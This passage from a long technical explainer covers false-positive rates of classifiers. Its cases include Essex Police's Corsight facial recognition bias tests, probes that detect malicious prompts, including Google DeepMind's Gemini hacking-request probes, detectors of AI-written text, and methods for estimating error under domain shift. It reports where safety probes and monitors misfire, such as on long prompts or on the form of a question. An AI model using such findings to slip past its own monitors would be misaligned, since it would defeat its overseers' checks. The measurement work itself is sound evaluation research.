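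The studies appear to disagree more on correct matches. ZDNet Korea (2026) reports that the system in Chelmsford identified Black people on the watchlist more often than white people, by 14.2 percentage points. In the laboratory's test, the gap was 3.2 points and not significant, with a 95% interval from about −1 to 7. That result is hard to reconcile with a 14-point gap under the laboratory's conditions, but it is compatible with a smaller one. The laboratory's test across all six combinations of sex and ethnicity gave a p-value of 0.15. Comparing only the highest and lowest groups, Black men at 94.3% and white men at 86.5%, gives a p-value of about 0.002 from the published standard errors, or between 0.03 and 0.04 after correcting for all 15 possible pairs. Because the choice of comparison determined whether the result was significant, the tester should choose the comparison before the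 test.

### Another vendor's threshold and the size of the watchlist

Before either study, Essex Police had said it would set its threshold at 0.6 or above to get equal false-positive rates across groups. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* explains that this number came from the laboratory's test of an NEC algorithm that police in London and South Wales use, whereas Essex bought Corsight's. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that experts criticised the force's equality assessment for relying entirely on tests of other forces' software.

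A score of 0.6 means different things for different algorithms. At that threshold, NEC's software had an FPR of 0.017% with a watchlist of 10,000. Corsight's result on the same video scales to about 0.003%, but it is based on two alerts from one person. Cognitec's software, tested on still photos with a much larger database, returned a false candidate in a third of searches even at 0.70. The differences between groups also change with the threshold, so if one algorithm has similar FPRs across groups at a given threshold, that is not evidence that another algorithm will.

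The force ran all its deployments at a setting of 55. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), the force's own review, reports that acceptance tests with police officers in July 2024 produced no false positives at 45. It doesn't give the number of officers or walks, so we can't compute a bound on the false-positive rate. In the laboratory's larger test, which used a far longer watchlist, a setting of 45 produced 48 false alerts.

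Jennings also relays the supplier's figures for an earlier Corsight algorithm, which put the false-match rate per comparison at 0.0005 for white women and 0.0011 for Black women. By these figures, the rate for Black women is 2.2 times the rate for white women. The review presents the difference of 0.0006 as a sign of fairness, but the difference between two small rates is always small. Computer Weekly reports that the US standards institute NIST, the supposed source of the figures, held no information to support them.

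Watchlist size can change whether a group's FPR meets police guidance without changing the ratio between groups. The National Physical Laboratory assumes that a watchlist one-tenth as long gives one-tenth as many false alerts. It compares the resulting rates with police guidance that suggests an FPR below 1 in 1,000 (0.1%). For Black women at a threshold of 45, the rate is 5.02% with 180,000 entries, 0.50% with 18,000 and 0.05% with 1,800, so only the shortest watchlist meets the guidance. For Black participants as a whole at a threshold of 55, the upper limit of 1.4% falls to 0.14% with 18,000 entries, which is still too high for the test to show that their rate is within the guidance. With 1,800 entries, the upper limit is 0.014%, which is within it.

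Essex's watchlists average about 2,000 people. At the laboratory's overall rate for watchlists of that length and a threshold of 55, the 2,586,230 faces that the force had scanned by February 2026 would have produced about 50 false alerts, but Jennings counts four. The mix of people scanned may explain part of the gap, since white participants made up only 42% of the laboratory's test and triggered none of its seven false alerts. Camera conditions probably matter too, as the system found 89% of watchlisted people in the laboratory's test but only about half in Chelmsford.

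Four false alerts are too few to compare groups, but the share bound still limits each group's rate. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the overall rate is 0.00035%. Even if every false alert had fallen on a group that makes up 1% of passers-by, that group's FPR would be at most 0.035%, about a third of what the guidance allows. This assumes that the force recognised every false alert and that the faces were roughly independent. The bound does not rule out that all four false alerts fell on a single ethnic group.

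The force stopped using the system in August 2025 and resumed in April 2026, after the supplier had changed the software. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* relays a company announcement of 353,000 more faces without a false match. At the old rate, that many faces would produce about 0.5 false alerts on average and none 58% of the time, so this result is no evidence that the new version makes fewer errors for any group.

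## Testing across environments

The subgroup rates in the police tests came from a single source of data, such as 401 people walking past the same cameras. An operator often needs a rate for a source that nobody has tested, such as a new product, another language or a different hospital. Each source with its own conditions is an environment. To learn how much the FPR varies between environments, a tester has to measure it in several that were not used to train the classifier or set its threshold.

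### Why a random split hides domain shift

Developers often pool their data, train on a random 80% and test on the rest. Each source then makes up about the same share of both parts, so the test data differ from the training data only by chance. The test estimates the FPR well for more data from the same sources in the same proportions, but it doesn't measure the FPR on a new source.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured the difference with probes, small classifiers trained on a language model's internal activations to detect malicious prompts. The data were about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, one of which consists of harmless emails from the energy company Enron. When the training data included other Enron emails, the probe classified 99.2% of the test emails correctly. When Fomin left all Enron emails out of training, it classified 82.6% correctly. Because the emails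 are all harmless, every error is a false positive, so the FPRs were 0.8% and 17.4%.

A likely reason is that the probe had partly learned to recognise datasets. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset from its activations with 96.6% accuracy. After Fomin merged two similar datasets, 11 of the remaining 17 contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so recognising one of those datasets was enough to label its prompts correctly. Fomin does not claim that such shortcuts cause the whole gap. Removing 14 features that depended on particular datasets barely changed the results, because other features took their place.

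Fomin's main comparison uses the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The AUC fell from 0.996 with random splits to 0.912 with whole datasets held out. But the AUC is a poor guide to false positives, because if every score in a new environment rose by the same amount, the FPR at a fixed threshold would go up while the AUC stayed the same.

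### Holding out whole environments

The procedure for a set of labelled environments is as follows:

1. Remove all data from one environment, along with any near-copies in the others.
2. Train the classifier on the remaining environments.
3. Set the threshold on those same environments, with the rule that will apply in use.
4. Freeze the threshold and count the false positives in the environment left out.
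5. Repeat for every environment, and publish each rate separately.

Each round trains a different classifier, so the procedure tests the training method rather than the final classifier that the operator will use. To test a finished classifier, an evaluator can run it, at its frozen threshold, on environments that its developer never used.

Many published comparisons leave out step 3. *Steer-to-Detect* (Liang and Li, 2026) proposes a detector of AI-written text and reports its TPR at an FPR of 1%, read off each test set's ROC curve. This means choosing a new threshold for every test set, so the FPR is 1% everywhere by construction. The paper's main tests on unfamiliar data also change which language model wrote the AI texts, which alters only the positives. The results are useful for comparing detectors, but an operator with one frozen threshold cannot use them to estimate how many human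 writers the detector will flag.

Fomin used a fixed threshold of 0.5 and noted that the best threshold varied widely across held-out datasets. An operator entering a new environment doesn't know which threshold would be best there, and the one they choose can be too strict or too lenient. The thresholds from public chat logs, for example, refused less live Claude traffic than intended.

### A prediction interval for the next environment

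Suppose a tester measures the FPR in six environments with 100,000 negatives in each. The sample size is 600,000 for a claim about those six environments, but only six for a claim about a seventh.

A random-effects model treats the environments as draws from a larger pool and estimates how much they differ. It usually works with log-odds, L = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the FPR in one environment. Log-odds can take any value, so an interval on this scale never produces a negative rate. If the log-odds in the pool follow a bell curve, a 95% prediction interval for a new environment is

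m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/K)

where K is the number of environments tested, m and s are the mean and standard deviation of their log-odds, and t comes from Student's t distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. Under the square root, the 1 allows for the new environment's own deviation from the mean, and the 1/K for uncertainty about the mean.

If six environments have FPRs centred on 0.25%, with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, then m is −5.99, t is 2.57, and the 95% prediction interval for a seventh environment runs from −8.77 to −3.21. Converting back with p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)) gives an FPR of 0.016% to 3.9%. The interval for the centre of the pool is much narrower, at 0.09% to 0.71%, and a reader could easily mistake it for the range for the next environment.

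| Environments tested | 95% prediction interval for the next one |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.002% to 26% |
| 6 | 0.016% to 3.9% |
| 20 | 0.03% to 2.1% |
| very many | 0.04% to 1.7% |

All rows assume the same centre and standard deviation. Testing more environments narrows the interval only up to a point, because the environments themselves differ. Collecting more messages from each environment hardly helps once each has a few dozen false positives, because the sampling variance of an observed log-odds is roughly one divided by the number of false positives. With 25 false positives, sampling adds only 0.04 to a variance of 1. With one or two per environment, sampling noise would inflate s, and an environment with none has no finite log-odds. In either case, the tester needs a hierarchical model like the one for small subgroups.

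Fomin's five harmless datasets show how wide a prediction interval can be in practice. When each dataset was held out in turn, the probe's FPR was 0.4% on Dolly (the instructions from Ant Group's test), 2.0% on OpenOrca, 4.9% on SoftAge, 7.6% on 10k_prompts_ranked and 17.4% on Enron. Pooling all 40,922 prompts gives an FPR of 6.8%, with a binomial interval from 6.6% to 7.0%. On the log-odds scale, the five rates have a mean of −3.29 and a standard deviation of 1.50. The resulting prediction interval for a sixth dataset runs from 0.04% to 78%, so five datasets are too few to support a useful claim about the next one.

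The formula assumes that the new environment resembles the tested ones as much as they resemble each other. The data cannot confirm this, and testers usually pick environments because the data are easy to get. Fomin warns that datasets built by similar methods make the measured gap too small. For example, five collections of chat prompts would give a narrow interval that does not apply to hospital notes.

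A cruder calculation doesn't assume a normal distribution, but it still assumes that the new environment resembles the tested ones. If seven environments come from the same pool, each is equally likely to have the highest FPR, so an untested seventh has a 1 in 7 chance of exceeding all six tested ones. At least 19 environments must be tested before the highest FPR among them is a 95% upper bound for the next one.

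### Representative sets, hard negatives and synthetic shifts

A representative set is a random sample of the negatives in one environment. It provides an estimate of the false-positive rate in that environment and an upper bound on it, and it can count as one of the K environments used to compute a prediction interval.

Hard negatives are harmless cases chosen because they look harmful, such as a question about how a famous data breach worked. Testing on them shows which kinds of case a classifier confuses and lets evaluators compare classifiers. An operator who can estimate the share of hard negatives in real traffic can use their FPR in the mixture formula, but that FPR alone isn't the rate in use.

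To create a synthetic shift, the tester takes existing cases and changes one feature, for instance by adding a long document to a short question. If the FPR jumps, the tester can attribute the jump to that change, which is hard to do with natural data. The size of the jump depends on how the tester built the cases, so it doesn't carry over directly to real long documents.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

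In January 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind published a study that used all three kinds of data. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with hacking. The four sets of harmless test cases were:

- 33,132 short coding prompts, mostly a stand-in for ordinary traffic;
- short security questions that experts had selected because they resemble attacks;
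- 812 very long prompts, made by adding whole code repositories to ordinary coding questions, with an average length of over 900,000 tokens;
- artificial conversations about security that seem to be leading up to an attack but never do. (All the published rates for this set are multiples of 1/61, so it probably contains 61 conversations.)

They set each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted average of error rates on separate validation data. An error rate on ordinary harmless prompts had a weight of 50, a rate of missed attacks 5, and an FPR on hard negatives 2. The validation data contained only short prompts unrelated to coding and short attacks, so the rule came down to minimising

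(50 × FPR + 5 × share of attacks missed) / 55

An increase of one percentage point in the false-positive rate (FPR) was worth accepting only if it reduced the rate of missed attacks by more than ten points. This rule sets no upper limit on the FPR. Long prompts and conversations did not influence the threshold.

| How the classifier combines its scores | Short coding prompts | Short security questions | Very long prompts | Security conversations | Long attacks missed |
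|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average over all tokens | 1.05% | 11.41% | 0.5% | 8.20% | 99.13% |
| Maximum of a running average | 1.01% | 16.78% | 13.55% | 75.41% | 1.73% |
| Sum of 20 single-token maxima | 1.12% | 6.04% | 82.14% | 9.84% | 0.0% |
| Attention-weighted average | 0.3% | 10.07% | 0.0% | 3.28% | 87.88% |
| The same, trained on long prompts too | 0.6% | 7.04% | 1.17% | 4.92% | 1.34% |
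| Maximum over averages of 10 tokens | 0.7% | 6.71% | 1.23% | 11.48% | 3.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a classifier | 0.3% | 14.09% | 0.7% | 19.67% | 6.06% |

The first three probes have almost the same FPR on short coding prompts, between 1.01% and 1.12%. Their FPRs range from 0.5% to 82.14% on very long prompts and from 8.20% to 75.41% on the conversations. A tester with only the short prompts would have no reason to prefer one probe over another. If 1% of harmless traffic were very long prompts like these, the third probe's overall FPR would rise from 1.12% to 1.93%.

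Much of the difference comes from how a probe combines thousands of token scores into one. If it averages them, a harmful sentence in a million tokens of code barely changes the result, so the probe raises few false alarms but misses nearly every long attack. If it takes the maximum, one high score is enough to flag the text, so the probe catches the hidden attack but, like Anthropic's token-by-token output classifier, has more chances of a false positive in longer text. If a stretch of text the length of a short prompt has a 1.12% chance of a false flag, a prompt with n independent stretches has a 1 − (1 − 0.0112)^n chance of at least one, which reaches 82% when n is about 153.

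Length is only part of the explanation, because the probe that takes a maximum over 10-token averages also has more chances for a false positive in a longer prompt, yet its FPR stays at 1.23%. Averaging first reduces the effect of single odd tokens, as in Anthropic's later classifier. Kramár and colleagues chose the 10-token probe for further experiments. They trained each design 100 times and kept the version that did best on the validation data. The designs based on single-token maxima varied widely between training runs, and they could not use validation data without long prompts to identify the runs that would fail on such prompts.

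The probe with the 75.41% false-positive rate on conversations wrongly flagged 46 of 61, with a 95% interval from 63% to 84%. It was trained on the average of its scores but used their maximum in practice, which may have raised the rate. This small sample is enough to show that the probe fails on such conversations, but not that any other probe is safe on them. For example, another design flagged only one of the 61, but its true rate could still be nearly 9%.

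Training on long prompts as well brought the attention-weighted probe's FPR to 1.17%, and the probe missed only 1.34% of long attacks, but training became 22 times as expensive. The study's results informed the probes Google has since deployed in Gemini, but the study doesn't report an FPR for live traffic.

### Probes that learned the form of a malicious question

In *False Sense of Security* (September 2025), Wang, Wei and colleagues tested simpler probes for malicious prompts in seven language models. They trained each probe on one harmless dataset, Alpaca, and one malicious dataset. Accuracy was over 98% on held-out data from the same two datasets, but fell by as much as 99 percentage points on new ones.

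That drop combines two kinds of error. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only malicious prompts, so low accuracy on them means missed attacks. On HarmBench, the probes missed between 69.5% and 100% of attacks. Dolly contains harmless instructions, so the probes' accuracy of 79.2% to 95.2% on it corresponds to an FPR of 4.8% to 20.8%. The probes failed mostly by missing attacks, but their FPR was also far too high for general use.

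The choice of malicious training data affected the FPR even though the harmless training data stayed the same. Across seven models, the FPR on Dolly was between 12.4% and 20.8% with BeaverTailsEval and between 4.8% and 11.0% with ForbiddenQuestions, which gave a lower FPR for every model. Fomin's probe on Llama-3.1-8B, one of the same models, had an FPR of 0.4% on Dolly after training on 16 other datasets, compared with 5.8% and 14.0% for the probes of Wang and colleagues. The studies used different types of classifier, so the more varied training data may not explain the whole difference.

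To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts but keep their grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these cleaned prompts correctly, an FPR of 63% to 92%. When GPT-4o then rephrased the cleaned prompts, the FPR dropped to 0% to 17.3%. Both versions had the same harmless meaning, so the probes must have been reacting largely to the form of the question. They also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe questions in XSTest, which use alarming words in innocent contexts, such as how to kill a Python process.

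The cleaned prompts are an extreme synthetic shift because they are near-copies of the malicious examples used in training. The experiment is strong evidence about the cause of the errors. The results on Dolly are a better guide to the false-positive rate on ordinary instructions, though they cover only one environment.

### Detectors of AI-written text

For detectors of AI-written text, the negatives are texts written by people. Almost anything written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 can serve as a negative without labelling, so researchers could test these detectors on many genres and groups of writers.

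In an early test, recounted in *Who Wrote This?* (2026), Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers and found an average FPR of 61.3%. Of the 91 essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector. In 2024, Dugan and colleagues released RAID, a benchmark that covers many genres and text generators. Most of the generators date from around 2023. The benchmark's age matters more for the TPR than for the FPR, since newer models change the AI-written texts but not the human-written ones.

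Recent tests with frozen thresholds still find large differences between environments. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) applied a threshold set on English text to Spanish text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) used benchmark texts to set a threshold for the open version of the Pangram detector, then ran the detector on web pages collected from 2019 to 2021.

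| Human-written text | Where the threshold came from | Intended FPR | Measured FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish texts | English texts | 5% | 11.8% |
| English-only web pages | English benchmark | 1% | 4.5% |
| Web pages partly in English | English benchmark | 1% | 28.5% |

False positives on the web pages clustered within sites, which suggests that page templates triggered many of them. The effective sample size is therefore smaller than the number of pages.

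Not all detectors fail this way. On a random sample of 20,100 of those old pages, the open Pangram model flagged 1,593, or 7.9%, while the company's commercial version flagged two. If the pages are independent, two errors in 20,100 give an upper bound of about 0.03% on the commercial version's false-positive rate. Visokay and colleagues also found that the open model and a second detector, Binoculars, made nearly independent errors on human text. Only 0.3% of 1.77 million English pages were flagged by both, so an operator who required both to agree would have far fewer false positives, but also a lower TPR.

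*Style as a Confound* (2026) found a similar range on academic texts from 2018 to 2022 by non-native writers, with FPRs from under 1% to nearly 100% depending on the detector. In *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026), a detector trained on another dataset flagged 339 of 2,000 human-written Wikipedia introductions, or 17%. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), two commercial detectors had low FPRs on essays from before ChatGPT, but the rate for one of them, GPTZero, rose about tenfold when "mixed" authorship and low-confidence verdicts also counted as flags.

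More recent texts are harder to use because nobody can be sure that a person wrote them. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) ran Pangram on abstracts from 2023 to 2025, which flagged 2.1% of those in chemistry and 26.6% of those in theology. Theologians may use AI more often than chemists, or their style may cause more false positives, and the flag rates alone cannot separate the two explanations. Running the detector on older abstracts from both fields would help, provided that human writing in those fields has not changed much since.

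To get recent texts that are certain to be human-written, researchers have to recruit people to write without AI. Visokay and colleagues used one such collection of 95 texts. Even if a detector flagged none of them, the upper bound on its false-positive rate would be 3.1%.

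## Estimating the rate in a new domain without labels

An operator who moves a classifier to a new hospital, language or product usually has plenty of inputs and scores from the new domain within a day, but no labels. The inputs and scores alone can't determine the FPR, because two domains can have the same inputs and scores but different correct labels. Every label-free method therefore relies on an assumption about what has changed.

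Suppose 1% of messages in the old domain are harmful, the classifier catches 90% of them, and its FPR is 0.1%. It then flags about 1% of all messages in that domain. In the new domain, it flags 2%. To keep the arithmetic short, this example treats all flagged messages as one kind of input and all unflagged messages as another.

| What changed | New base rate | New FPR | New precision |
|---|---|---|---|
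| Label shift: more harmful messages, each type looks as before | 2.1% | 0.1% | 95% |
| Covariate shift: more messages of the flagged kind, with the same share harmful | 1.9% | 0.2% | 90% |
| Concept shift: all the extra flagged messages are harmless | 1.0% | 1.1% | 45% |

The FPR differs by a factor of eleven across the three rows, although the unlabelled data are the same. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this for accuracy in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even a tester who knows the old domain and the new inputs perfectly can identify an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only if the assumptions allow just one relation between inputs and labels in the new domain. In their example, the inputs come from two overlapping bell curves, and the share drawn from each changes. Assuming covariate shift gives a different error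 rate from assuming label shift, so a method that is right in one case is wrong in the other.

Some weak assumptions narrow the range without settling it. The flag rate, f, is still an upper bound on the FPR if the classifier does no worse than chance in the new domain. If the operator also knows that at most a share b of messages is harmful, then

(f − b) / (1 − b) ≤ FPR ≤ f

If 2% of messages are flagged and at most 1.5% are harmful, the FPR is between about 0.5% and 2%. A tester can also compute a bound that holds for every shift up to a stated size. The methods below give a single estimate instead of a range, so they need stronger assumptions.

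| Method | What must stay the same in the new domain |
|---|---|
| Importance weighting | the chance that a given input is harmful |
| Base-rate estimation | how positives look and how negatives look |
| Average confidence | the match between scores and the chance of being right |
| Thresholded confidence | the confidence level below which the share of cases equals the error rate |
| Agreement between models | the link between how often models agree and how often they are right |
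| Matching scores to old labels | the base rate |

*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) allows the base rate and a few input features to change together, but assumes that the distribution of the remaining features, given the label and those few features, stays the same.

### Reweighting the old negatives

Under covariate shift, a given input is as likely to be harmless in the new domain as in the old one. By Bayes' rule, its frequency among the new negatives is

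P_new(x | negative) = P_new(x) × P(negative | x) / P_new(negative)

The same equation holds for the old domain. Dividing one by the other removes P(negative | x) and leaves P_new(x) / P_old(x) times a constant. A tester can therefore give each labelled negative the weight w = P_new(x) / P_old(x) and compute

estimated FPR = sum of w over flagged negatives / sum of w over all negatives

The constant appears in both sums and cancels, so the tester doesn't need to know the new base rate.

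Suppose a tester has 10,000 labelled negatives from a general chat service and wants to estimate the FPR for a hospital. Only 100 (1%) of the negatives are about medicine, compared with half of the hospital's harmless messages. Each medical message therefore gets a weight of 50%/1% = 50, and each other message gets a weight of 50%/99% = 0.505. If the classifier flags 2 medical messages and 5 others, the unweighted FPR is 0.07%, but the weighted FPR is (2 × 50 + 5 × 0.505)/10,000 = 1.03%.

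Nearly all of that estimate comes from two messages, so it is much less precise than a sample of 10,000 suggests. If every message has the same error variance v, the variance of a weighted average is v × Σw²/(Σw)², while a plain average of n messages has variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

Here Σw is 10,000 and Σw² is 100 × 50² + 9,900 × 0.505², or about 252,500, so the 10,000 negatives have an effective sample size of about 396. If the classifier had flagged none of them, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3/396 = 0.76% instead of 3/10,000 = 0.03%.

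Even 0.76% may be too low, because the formula assumes the same error rate for medical and other messages. A classifier with an FPR of 3% on medical messages and zero on the rest would produce no false positives on the 10,000 messages about 5% of the time, and its FPR at the hospital would be 1.5%. The remedy is to label more medical negatives from any source where the same inputs have the same labels. Labeling another 900 would raise the effective sample size to about 3,600.

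For real text, nobody knows P_new(x) or P_old(x). The usual solution is to train a second classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. If it trains on equal numbers of each and gives an input a probability d of being new, that input's weight is d/(1 − d). *Is Cross-Validation the Gold Standard to Evaluate Model Performance?* (2024) estimates weights this way and proves that the resulting intervals have the intended coverage if the model for the weights has the right form. A tester working with text can rarely check whether it does.

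The method also breaks down when the domains are easy to tell apart. The second classifier then gives almost every old input a d near 0, and the few old inputs that resemble new ones dominate the estimate. This is a realistic problem for safety probes, since Fomin could nearly always identify a prompt's dataset from the model's activations. New inputs with no counterpart in the old data get no weight, because no labelled example represents them.

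Testers often cap the weights to keep a few cases from dominating the estimate. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses a cap of 5. In the hospital example, that cap would raise the effective sample size from 396 to about 6,000, which would make the estimate look more reliable. But medical messages would make up only 9% of the weighted sample instead of half, so the estimated FPR would fall from 1.03% to 0.23%, further from the hospital's rate.

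### Estimating a new base rate

Pure label shift leaves the FPR and TPR unchanged. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, combine the old values with the new flag rate to estimate the new base rate:

new base rate = (new flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction again, with the classifier in place of the imperfect labeller.

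Lipton and colleagues imagine a pneumonia classifier trained on X-rays from patients, 0.1% of whom have the disease. It flags about 0.1% of patients for several months, then 5% during one week in January. If its TPR is 80% and its FPR is 0.02%, the formula gives a January base rate of 6.2%, and precision rises from 80% to 99.6%. The new base rate and precision are estimated using the unlabelled X-rays, but the FPR is still the 0.02% from the old test.

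If a new X-ray machine had caused the extra flags and the base rate were still 0.1%, the FPR would be about 4.9%, but the formula would still give a base rate of 6.2%. The estimate is obviously wrong only if the flag rate is below the old FPR or above the old TPR, which makes the estimated base rate negative or above 100%.

The formula is also fragile when positives are rare. For the messaging service with a base rate of 0.01%, a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 0.1%, the flag rate is 0.109%. If a small test gave an FPR of 0.08%, the formula would return a base rate of 0.032%, about three times the true rate. If the test gave 0.12%, the result would be negative. Lipton and colleagues prove an error bound that grows when a class is rare or when the classifier separates the classes poorly.

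Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, use the scores instead of just the flags. For a classifier whose score s is the probability that a case is positive, with base rate b₀ in training, their method works as follows:

1. Start with b = b₀ as the guess for the new base rate.
2. Multiply each new case's s by b/b₀ and its 1 − s by (1 − b)/(1 − b₀), then rescale the two so that they add up to 1.
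3. Take the average of the corrected scores as the new b.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until b stops changing.

They trained a neural network on 1,000 artificial cases, half of them positive, and applied it to test sets of 1,000 cases with other base rates. When the true base rate was 10%, their method gave 14.7% on average over ten runs, and the formula based on flags gave 18.1%. At 90%, the estimates were 85.6% and 80.9%. Both methods gave estimates between the training base rate of 50% and the true rate. An estimate that is off by several percentage points would be useless for a base rate of 0.01%.

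Correcting the scores changes the FPR if the operator keeps the same threshold. With a training base rate of 50% and a new one of 10%, an original score of 0.9 becomes a corrected score of 0.5. An operator who flags corrected scores above 0.5 is in effect using a threshold of 0.9 on the original scores. Under label shift, the FPR at that threshold is the share of negatives from the old domain that scored above 0.9, so the tester can measure it without new labels.

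### Confidence and agreement

A third group of methods estimates errors from the classifier's confidence. Suppose a classifier's score is the probability that a message is harmful, and the threshold for flagging is 0.5. Its confidence is then the score for a flagged message and one minus the score for a passed one. The average confidence method estimates the error rate as one minus the mean confidence over the new data. This works if the scores are calibrated on that data, meaning that decisions made with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Developers can check calibration on old data, but calibration often fails after a shift.

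Garg and colleagues use confidence only to rank cases. Their method, average thresholded confidence, sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old cases below it equals the classifier's error rate on those cases. The share of new cases below the same threshold is the estimated error rate in the new domain. For example, if the classifier errs on 4% of old cases, the threshold is set so that 4% of them fall below it. If 9% of new cases fall below it, the estimated error rate is 9%.

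A different approach is to train two models on the same data with different random seeds and use the share of cases on which they disagree as the error estimate. Garg and colleagues compared all three methods on shifts in images and text, after calibrating the scores on old data. These are some of the average errors in their accuracy estimates, in percentage points:

| New data | Average confidence | Disagreement | Thresholded confidence |
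|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photos, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Amazon product reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Online comments, by toxicity | 11.0 | 16.7 | 7.1 |
| Photos of living things, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Photos of living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

Thresholded confidence does best in every row, but its error nearly triples when the new data contain subtypes the model has not seen. Its estimate was off by 7 points on the toxicity task, which is the closest to a safety classifier.

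Earlier work plotted many models' accuracy on new data against their accuracy on old data and often found a straight line, after a transformation that stretches values near 0 and 1. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) did the same with agreement, the share of cases on which a pair of neural networks agree, and found nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a tester can fit the line from agreement and use it to estimate a model's accuracy on new data from its accuracy on old data.

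On photos with artificial fog, for instance, the agreement line had a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. For a network with 95% accuracy on clear photos, the agreement line predicts 88.3% accuracy in fog, and the line through the actual accuracies predicts 87.4%.

When the agreement points did not lie on a line, the accuracy points did not either, so the tester can see from unlabelled data that the estimate is unreliable. On eight shifts that passed this check, the better version of the method had an average error of between 0.27 and 3.93 percentage points. On two that failed, images of cancer tissue and photos from wildlife cameras, the average error was about 5 points. The check has limits, because the two lines matched only for neural networks. With random forests, logistic regression and several other kinds of model, agreement could follow a straight line with the wrong slope.

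### Why accurate accuracy estimates fail at an FPR of 0.1%

The best result in that study, an error of 0.27 percentage points, is excellent for a model whose accuracy is 80% or 90%. But for an FPR of 0.1%, the same error is almost three times the rate, and an error of 7 points is seventy times the rate.

Greater precision would not be enough, because accuracy combines two kinds of error:

error rate = base rate × (1 − TPR) + (1 − base rate) × FPR

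If 1% of messages are harmful, a fall in the TPR from 90% to 60% and a rise in the FPR from 0.1% to 0.4% each add 0.3 points to the error rate. A tester who knew only the overall accuracy, even exactly, could not tell which had happened.

A tester can use confidence methods to estimate false positives alone by computing Zou and colleagues' machine FPR from the classifier's own scores, but cannot correct the estimate's bias without human labels. If ten wrongly flagged messages each had a score of 0.99, each would count as 0.01 false positives, for a total of 0.1 instead of ten. Calibration at such high scores is also hard to verify, because at an FPR of 0.1%, a sample of 10,000 negatives from the old domain contains only about ten false positives.

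Disagreement misses errors that models share, the same weakness as in Ant Group's majority vote among detectors.

These methods can still help an operator rank new domains by their likely false-positive rates, or raise an alarm during live use. But when the rate is near 0.1%, auditing a few hundred flags from the new domain gives a far better estimate.

### A churn model and two causes of the same shift

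Leest and colleagues tested what happens when the assumption is wrong. Their classifier predicts which customers of a music streaming service will churn, meaning not renew their subscriptions. In one scenario, they increased the share of customers who rarely listened. In another, they imitated a failed database join by setting recorded listening activity to zero for a random half of the customers. Both changes lower recorded activity, but only the first raises the true churn rate.

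They compared importance weighting with optimal transport. Optimal transport pairs new cases with labelled old cases so that the features change as little as possible, then carries the old labels over to the new cases. It assumes that the recorded features have changed but the outcomes have not. The table gives the error in the estimated F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, averaged over 30 draws of data.

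| Cause of the shift | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| More inactive customers | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well for the cause it assumes and did worse than doing nothing for the other. After the failed join, many active customers had a recorded activity of zero. Importance weighting treated them like the truly inactive customers in the old data, who often leave. If the classifier flagged one of these active customers, the method would tend to count the false positive as a correct flag. When both changes happened together, the old score was the best estimate. The errors in the table can't be converted into errors in the FPR because F1 ignores true negatives.

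Leest and colleagues propose finding out which part of the data pipeline has changed and reproducing the fault on labelled old data. If the tester finds in a log that a join failed for half of the customers, they delete the affected features from a random half of the old customers' records, weight the old data by features that the fault did not touch, and run the classifier again. Across several faults that left values missing from the churn data, the average error in estimated accuracy was 3.0 points with this method, 4.9 with importance weighting, and 13.5 with no correction. For a loan-default model with missing values, however, assuming no change gave a better estimate of F1.

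These experiments used simulated faults that the researchers had already identified. In a twelve-week illustration, the method also missed a sharp performance drop in week 8, when the churn rate nearly doubled for reasons the researchers could not establish. Labels in that case took 37 days to arrive.

The same approach suits a safety classifier when a known technical fault changes its inputs. If a software update starts cutting messages off after 500 words, the operator can cut the labelled negatives off at the same point and count how many the classifier flags.

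### Why confidence underestimates error

In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied detectors used to find ships and buoys among radar echoes from the sea. Waves change these echoes from hour to hour. They used 71 recordings made over three days in November 2022, with a simulated target added. They trained eight detectors on one recording each and estimated each detector's error rate on each of the other 70, which gave 560 comparisons with the true rate.

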